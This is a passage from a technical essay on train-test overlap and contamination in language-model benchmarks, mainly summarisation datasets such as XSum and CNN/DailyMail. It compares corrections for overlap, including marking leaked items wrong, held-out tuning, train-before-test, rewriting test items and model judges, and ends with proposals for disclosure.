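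| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | GSM8K items leaked | Average score | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. This is convincing evidence that its training data contained several test sets, but the 16.6 points it loses don't measure the inflation in its score, because it might have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway. On GPQA, marking leaked items wrong lowers ERNIE's score from 59.15 to 32.81. Its accuracy on the remaining items works out at about 50%, close to the other three models' scores on the full benchmark (48% to 51%). If the leaked items were no easier or harder than the rest, inflation accounts for about 9 of the 26 points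 lost.

Qin and colleagues point out that finding no matches doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a match. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's questions but stores different reference programs for many of them. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but it reproduced both the question and the stored program in only 6.1% of cases. Its Anti-Hack score on HumanEval+ is 78.66 if both have to match and 1.22 if only the question does.

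The researchers also looked for leaked information in the work of coding agents. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules that were in a benchmark's hidden tests but not in the instructions it was given, compared with one task for its predecessor. The facts that *BHASA* found in models' summaries but not in the BBC articles are a similar but weaker sign of exposure, because they could have come from other coverage of the same events. A hidden rule about a program's output is much less likely to have come from another source.

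### Why the adjustment doesn't carry over to ROUGE

Marking leaked items wrong makes some sense when an answer is either right or wrong and the aim is to give no credit for possible recall. With ROUGE, almost any competent summary gets part of the points. If a share $d$ of the items has leaked, and the model averages $S_{\text{leaked}}$ on those and $S_{\text{clean}}$ on the rest, giving the leaked items zero lowers the score by

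$$
S_{\text{all}}-S_{\text{adjusted}}=d\,S_{\text{leaked}}.
$$

But if the leaked items are otherwise as easy as the rest, the inflation is only $d\,(S_{\text{leaked}}-S_{\text{clean}})$. Suppose 20% of a test set has leaked, and a model's ROUGE-1 is 50 on those items and 30 on the others. Its overall score is 34, its score without the leak would have been 30, and its adjusted score is 24. A model that scored 30 on every item, and so gained nothing from the leak, would also have an adjusted score of 24. For a model like GPT-2 Large, which gained almost nothing from leaks before fine-tuning, the adjustment could lower the score by far more than the leak had raised it.

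The leaked items would also be hard to find. Under Qin and colleagues' standard, a model would have to reproduce a whole CNN/DailyMail article and its summary exactly. Few leaked items would pass, and small differences between versions of the dataset, such as numbered codes in place of names, would rule out more. Requiring only the summary would catch more leaks, but a short summary, such as a five-word one from SAMSum, could match by coincidence.

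The adjustment can't correct for training-split exposure, which raises scores across the whole test set and so leaves no particular items to mark wrong.

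## Evaluation designs that remove or correct for overlap

An evaluator who suspects overlap can change the model's training, the test items or the scoring. Researchers developed most of these remedies for test-item leakage. Several don't address training on a benchmark's training split, which is probably the larger problem for summarisation scores from Flan-tuned models.

| Design | Test-item leakage | Training-split exposure | Task exposure |
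|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out all summarisation data from tuning | removes leaks in the tuning mixture | removes it from the mixture | removes it from the mixture |
| Delete matching text before training | removes close copies | leaves it | leaves it |
| Test on newer articles | removes it until later models train on them | leaves it | leaves it |
| Train every model on the task before testing | leaves it | evens it out | evens it out |
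| Rewrite the test items | may reduce its effect | leaves it | leaves it |
| Use judges instead of ROUGE | reduces the reward for reciting references | reduces the reward for copying their style | leaves it |

### Holding out summarisation

For each cluster of tasks they evaluated, Wei and colleagues tuned a separate FLAN model on the other clusters. They reported no results for a model tuned without the summarisation cluster. Such a model would not have been trained on CNN/DailyMail, XSum or similar datasets, except for any examples in its pretraining data. The hold-out would also have to include ReCoRD, because its passages contain CNN and Daily Mail bullet points.

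Each tuning run of Wei and colleagues' 137-billion-parameter model took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, so tuning a separate model for every cluster is expensive. Smaller models cost less, but their results are harder to interpret because instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at the held-out types of task. Adding more clusters to the training data generally raised scores on held-out tasks, so removing summarisation, the largest cluster, could weaken a model's general ability to follow instructions. The difference between a model tuned on all of Flan and one tuned without summarisation would therefore probably overstate how much the overlap inflates scores.

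Google released Flan-T5 in several sizes, but none was instruction-tuned without summarisation data. Google's *Model Card for FLAN-T5 XXL* describes the models as T5 with further training on "more than 1000 additional tasks". These tasks come from Flan 2022, which includes all eleven summarisation datasets from the first FLAN mixture. A "zero-shot" XSum score for Flan-T5 therefore comes from a model that was trained on XSum's training split and then given no examples in the prompt. The same is true of its scores on CNN/DailyMail, SAMSum and Newsroom. On a summarisation dataset outside the mixture, "zero-shot" would mean that the model had been trained to summarise, but not in that dataset's style.

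### Deleting matches before training

Decontamination takes much less work than a hold-out, since developers just search their data and delete what matches. It protects only the benchmarks they search for, and the benchmark lists used for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 did not include CNN/DailyMail, XSum or SAMSum.

Adding CNN/DailyMail to Tülu 3's list might have affected ReCoRD. If ReCoRD's passages include a fifth of the CNN/DailyMail test articles, the overlap is ten times the developers' 2% limit.

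Developers' searches have become more thorough since then, but the choice of benchmarks has not changed much. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It combines exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning, so it should find paraphrases that an n-gram search misses. The benchmarks cover areas such as computer work, customer service and mathematics, but not summarisation. The comparison also leaves out the reference answers, which a search for summarisation data would need because a reference summary can leak without its article.

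Removing every test item from the mixture still leaves the benchmark's training split. A developer can remove that too by dropping the whole dataset, as T0's developers in effect did with Newsroom. The model still learns to summarise news from other datasets, but not in the style of the dataset that evaluators will use.

### Newer articles

A model can't have trained on an article that appeared after its training data was collected, so Goyal and colleagues chose articles from 2022 for their human study. Test sets selected by date in papers from 2025 include Xu and colleagues' BBC articles from early 2024 and the 168 recent legal briefs in *BriefMe*. In 2026, Liu and colleagues commissioned new reference summaries for existing documents, which protects against leaked references but not leaked documents.

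Comparing scores on older and newer test items can reveal very large effects. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten competition programming problems from before 2021 and none of a set of newer ones. Nobody has found a drop like that in summarisation. Scores on the new BBC articles and legal briefs were only slightly lower than on the old ones, and such small differences are hard to interpret because the old and new documents also differ in other ways.

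Suppose a model gets a ROUGE-1 of 35 on XSum and 31 on BBC articles from 2026. It may have scored higher on XSum because it had seen some of the test pages. But the new articles may also concern people and events the model knows nothing about, or the BBC may now write longer opening sentences with more details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat.

A baseline that can't memorise anything helps separate these explanations. On XSum, copying the first sentence left in the article gives a ROUGE-1 of 16.3. If the same rule scored 13 on the new articles, their reference summaries would be further from the articles' wording, and that would explain at least part of the model's four-point drop without memorisation. This is only a rough check, because a model's score needn't fall by the same amount as the baseline's. Older published scores also remain incomparable with scores on the new set,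 so an evaluator has to run every system again.

Test sets that avoid overlap by using recent articles also go out of date. Articles from early 2024 now predate the training cutoffs of most current models, so those models may have seen them. Keeping a test set private makes it usable for longer, but as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out, everyone else must then trust one organisation's judgement that the test is sound.

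Using new articles doesn't remove the advantage of training on an older dataset from the same source. If an evaluator builds the 2026 set the way Narayan and colleagues built XSum, a model trained on XSum will still have learned the style of the references. New references in a different style would remove most of that advantage. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues paid freelance writers to write such references, but for only 50 articles per dataset.

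### Giving every model the same practice

Evaluators can also accept that models have already been trained on a task and train all of them further on it before testing. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, after finding that newer models seemed to use computing power much more efficiently than older ones.

They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to describe practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. To compare models of different sizes, the researchers fitted the equation

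$$
A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\varepsilon .
$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the amount of computation used in pretraining, $r$ is the accuracy from guessing and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Models start to do better than guessing when $\log C$ passes $c_e$, and $\alpha$ is how fast they improve after that. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average accuracy gap between them at equal $C$.

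They then fine-tuned every model on the same data and fitted the equation again. The data were about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and the other multiple-choice tests, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gap before the extra training | Gap after it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
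| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the gaps after training is statistically significant. Older models improved a lot, some from chance level, while newer ones improved much less, presumably because they had already had similar training.

Real differences between models seem to have remained after heavy fine-tuning, since models with more pretraining still scored higher and the equation fitted the scores better than before. The researchers also checked that the method removes an advantage they had created themselves. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, which put the copies 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. After they gave both groups further training, the gap was 0.6 points on each benchmark.

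The ARC and HellaSwag results are the most relevant to summarisation. In the usual version of these tests, the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability, and newer models did not score significantly higher. They did better only when they had to choose from a list of options, so they were better at the format but not necessarily at answering the questions. A model that has learned that an XSum summary should be one sentence in the style of a BBC introduction has a similar advantage.

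The comparison may not fully carry over to summarisation, because summarisation datasets differ much more in what makes a good answer. Training on other multiple-choice questions was enough to close the gap on ARC and HellaSwag, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the training data need only resemble the task, not the particular test set. But training T0 on CNN/DailyMail and XSum did not improve its scores on Newsroom, so an evaluator would probably need XSum's own training split to correct XSum scores.

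### Effects on rankings

Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt then developed the idea into a general procedure, which they call train-before-test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied it to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, using up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's training data. For each pairing of model and benchmark, they tried three learning rates, kept the version that did best on a validation set, and scored it on the test set.

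They measured how far two benchmarks agree about the order of the models with Kendall's $\tau$. If $P$ pairs of models come in the same order on both benchmarks and $Q$ pairs come in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

$$
\tau=\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}.
$$

After the extra training, average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. This means that the share of cases in which two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better rose from about 76% to about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. One of the largest increases was for NQ-Open, a question-answering test whose average agreement with the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

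More agreement isn't necessarily better, because two models may have different strengths. The researchers think the method removes differences in exposure. They found that how well a base model predicted ordinary text from 2025 before fine-tuning was a fairly good indicator of its rank afterwards ($\tau$ = 0.78). This suggests that the new rankings reflect properties the models had before the extra training. For instruction-tuned models, $\tau$ was only 0.51, which the researchers attribute to instruction tuning making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

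A benchmark scored this way might also give developers less reason to train for it in advance. *Leaderboard Incentives* models benchmarking as a game between developers and proves that ordinary benchmarks have no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, training every model before the test produces exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality. LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard, already uses this procedure.

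No published study appears to have used train-before-test to correct summarisation scores. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt started from 37 benchmarks in a standard software package, each with at least 1,000 training examples, and none of them tests summarisation. They also dropped most benchmarks that require written answers, because these are too hard for the smallest models and slow to run, as base models tend to keep writing until they reach the length limit.

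Wang, Meng and colleagues came close to correcting for overlap, though they didn't set out to, by tuning several open models on the same multilingual summarisation data. The tuned models' scores are therefore reasonably comparable with one another, but tuned Vicuna's aren't comparable with GPT-4's, because GPT-4 didn't get the same training.

Train-before-test would, in a sense, return summarisation to the older practice of training each system on the benchmark's own training split, which everyone expected when See and colleagues compared systems on CNN/DailyMail in 2017.

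### How it would work on XSum

Take two models: A, which practised on XSum as part of a Flan-style mixture, and B, which has never trained on XSum. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Search both models' training data for XSum test items, if the data are available, and set aside any matches.
2. Score both models on the remaining test articles with the same instruction.
3. Fine-tune both on the same sample of XSum's training split, say 50,000 articles, trying the same range of settings for each.
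4. Choose the best version of each model on the validation split.
5. Score these versions on the same test articles as in step 2.

Here are some invented ROUGE-1 scores:

| | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 36 | 42 |
| Model B | 23 | 40 |
| A's lead | 13 | 2 |

In this example, 11 points of A's original lead came from better preparation for XSum, including any advantage in following the instruction. A might be better by the other two points, or it might still be benefiting from its head start. To see how that could happen, let $S_A(n)$ and $S_B(n)$ be the models' scores after training on $n$ XSum articles. If A had already seen $n_0$ articles and both models then train on another $k$, A's lead is

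$$
S_A(n_0+k)-S_B(k)=\big[S_A(k)-S_B(k)\big]+\big[S_A(n_0+k)-S_A(k)\big].
$$

The first bracket is the lead A would have with equal practice, and the second is what remains of its head start. The second shrinks as $k$ grows, provided that extra articles eventually stop raising the scores. The evaluator should record both scores at several points during training and check that they have levelled off. Stopping after 1,000 articles could leave much of A's head start in place.

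The extra training doesn't correct for leaked test items and may make their effect more visible, as fine-tuning on clean training splits did in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment. Step 1 therefore matters, but it can't be done for models whose developers don't publish their data. Many commercial models can't be evaluated this way anyway, because their providers don't easily allow fine-tuning.

Training on XSum teaches both models to imitate references that often contain details missing from the article, so the corrected scores show which model learns to do this better. That may be useful to someone who plans to fine-tune a summariser on their own data, but it is little help in choosing an unmodified chatbot to summarise news, and could even lead a user to pick the worse model. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt recommend using the method alongside direct testing.

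### A version without a training set

XSum has plenty of training data, but many newer benchmarks have none, and the choice of substitute data can affect scores a lot. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

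Their alternative, published in March 2026, uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The model first practises on a single example with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then trains on the test questions without their answers. For each question it writes 32 responses, and the training rewards those that agree with the most common answer.

With this method, the correlation between model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Models that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning had scored an average of 27 points above their base model. The method removed most of that advantage, although models trained on the output of a much stronger model kept a lead. On GSM8K, the whole process took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing for a small model, compared with 32 times for train-before-test with a large training set.

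Training on test questions could inflate a model's scores on them, so Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of a test set and compared their scores on the two halves. The scores were almost the same, so the models seem to have learned the task rather than the particular questions.

The second stage rewards the most common of a model's 32 answers, so it is a poor fit for summarisation, where the 32 summaries of an article will usually all be different. Wang and Heckel note a similar problem with writing code. An evaluator could reward the summary that most resembles the other 31, but this would reinforce the way the model already summarises instead of teaching it XSum's style. The model would learn about the reference summaries only from the single example in the first stage, which is unlikely to make up for thousands of training articles.

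### Rewriting the test items

Rewording a test item might prevent a model from using a memorised copy of it. *Clean-Eval* (Zhu et al., 2023) used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase test items and to translate them into other languages and back. It then used the same model to remove versions whose meaning had changed, and kept the remaining version least similar to the original.

They didn't know what their test model had trained on, so they simulated a leak in the prompt. In the leaked condition, the example in the prompt was the test item itself, complete with its answer. In the clean condition, it came from another split. In the rewritten condition, the prompt again contained the original item, but the model had to answer the rewritten version. These are the ROUGE-1 scores for summarisation:

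| Dataset | Clean | Leaked | Leaked, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 21.18 | 23.38 | 23.14 |
| XSum | 22.97 | 33.64 | 33.09 |

In Zhu and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed little of the score increase caused by the leak. It removed about half a point of the 10.7-point increase on XSum and 0.24 of the 2.2 points on CNN/DailyMail. These results contradict their conclusion that the method "effectively mitigates data contamination".

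This isn't surprising, because they changed at most the first three sentences of long texts, to save money, and don't describe any change to the reference summaries. A model that recognised the rest of the article could still copy the summary from its prompt and get full credit for every matching word. Rewriting whole articles might work better, particularly if the model saw them in training, because it probably remembers them less exactly than text in its prompt.

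A second problem is that a rewritten benchmark can give scores that are too low or too high, and an evaluator can't tell which without a clean model for comparison. On SNLI, an inference benchmark, the model scored 73.67 in the clean condition but 62.00 on rewritten items, even though the original answers were in the prompt, probably because rewriting had made some items harder or changed their correct answers. On GSM8K, the model scored higher on rewritten items, with 50.67 compared with 12.33 in the clean condition.

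Rewriting the articles would not correct for training-split exposure, since a model trained to write in XSum's style can do so just as well from a paraphrased article. Rewriting the references in a different style would reduce that advantage but make the scores incomparable with earlier ones.

### Judges instead of ROUGE

A person or a model can rate a summary against the article without seeing a reference, so the summary gets no credit merely for matching the reference's wording. This can reverse a ranking, as it did for T0 and GPT-3 on BBC news.

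Judging summaries also changes how leaked references affect scores. A model that recited every XSum reference would get a perfect ROUGE score. But Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues' raters judged most of those references unfaithful to the article, so reciting them would have lowered a good model's ratings. Reciting references could raise a model's ratings on datasets where the references are better.

A model may have read the test article many times, along with other reports and good summaries of the same event. This memory could also help it pick out the main point more reliably than it would for an unfamiliar story. A judge can't tell from a good summary whether the model worked it out from the text. Judging therefore works best on new articles, which remove most of this advantage.

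Human judges are expensive and often disagree, so most recent studies use models as judges, but these have weaknesses too. In Wang, Meng and colleagues' study, GPT-4o rated Vicuna's summaries as more relevant after tuning, while human checkers found more invented content. These findings are compatible because relevance and accuracy are different qualities, but an evaluation based only on the relevance ratings would have missed the increase in invented content.

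A judge trained on the same mixture could bring back the bias that the evaluator wanted to remove. A Flan-tuned judge has been trained to produce XSum references when asked for a summary, so it may favour summaries in that style, especially if its rating depends on the probability it assigns to the text. It may also have memorised the reference for a particular article. If a summary then includes a name that is in the reference but not in the article, the judge may accept the name as correct instead of marking it as unsupported.

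The strength of these effects is unknown but would be fairly easy to test. An evaluator could write two versions of each summary with the same facts, one in XSum's style and one in plain style, and have a Flan-tuned judge, a judge trained without Flan data and some human readers choose between them. If only the Flan-tuned judge prefers the XSum style, it does so because it saw that style in training. A simpler precaution is to use judges from several developers and check a sample of their ratings against human ones, though these judges may still share training data.

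Measures such as BERTScore don't avoid the problem, because they still compare the summary with a reference. Using larger models' summaries as the references, as Xu and colleagues did, may give an advantage to models that write like those larger ones.

### What developers and evaluators should disclose

These corrections are easier to choose when developers say what data they trained their models on. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues argue that any developer who publishes results on a public test set should also release the training data or report how much of the test set appears in that data. They compare this to the expectation that statisticians publish confidence intervals.

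Researchers checked the main models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Four developers had released their training data, and five had published usable overlap figures, some only after the researchers contacted them. The other 21 had not given enough information. The standard was quite low, since a developer could pass by describing its method clearly, even if the method was poor.

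Zhang, Klyman and colleagues accept that a single overlap percentage can mislead. When they searched the Pile, a public training corpus, their example of overlap with a summarisation test was a news quotation about the families of "the 96". That match doesn't show that the Pile contains the test article, let alone its summary. Developers also measure overlap in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare. The researchers tried to introduce a common procedure, and a few companies showed interest, but it didn't spread because developers had little incentive to be open.

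Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that nobody can reliably detect or prevent training on the test task, so they prefer to correct for it. That is a good argument against relying on disclosure alone. But the correction requires fine-tuning, which evaluators can't do on many commercial models. For those models, a list of training datasets may be the best information available, and disclosing it takes a developer much less work than searching trillions of tokens.

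For summarisation, the larger gap in the proposal is that it defines overlap using only test data. A developer could train on all 204,045 articles in XSum's training split and truthfully report 0% overlap. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues mention that future measures could cover overlap in tasks or subjects, but they don't ask developers to report it now. They also ask for overlap figures only on benchmarks where the developer publishes its own results, which leaves out the many summarisation scores that outside researchers produce, such as those Goyal and colleagues produced for T0.

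A useful report of a summarisation score would include:

- the version of the dataset, the split, the prompt and the variant of ROUGE
- whether the model trained on that dataset's training split at any stage, including late pretraining, and on how many examples
- any other summarisation datasets in its training data
- the results of separate searches for the test articles, the reference summaries and the two together, with the search settings
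- for a model judge, its name and whether it trained on the same datasets

Outside evaluators can't always supply all of this, but they can say which parts are unknown. For Flan-T5 on XSum, they could write that the prompt contained no examples and that the model had trained on XSum's training split and at least ten other summarisation datasets. They could also write that the CONDA register lists XSum for C4, the corpus used to pretrain T5. They should add that Flan 2022 also draws on Super-NaturalInstructions, whose XSum tasks don't record which split their articles came from.
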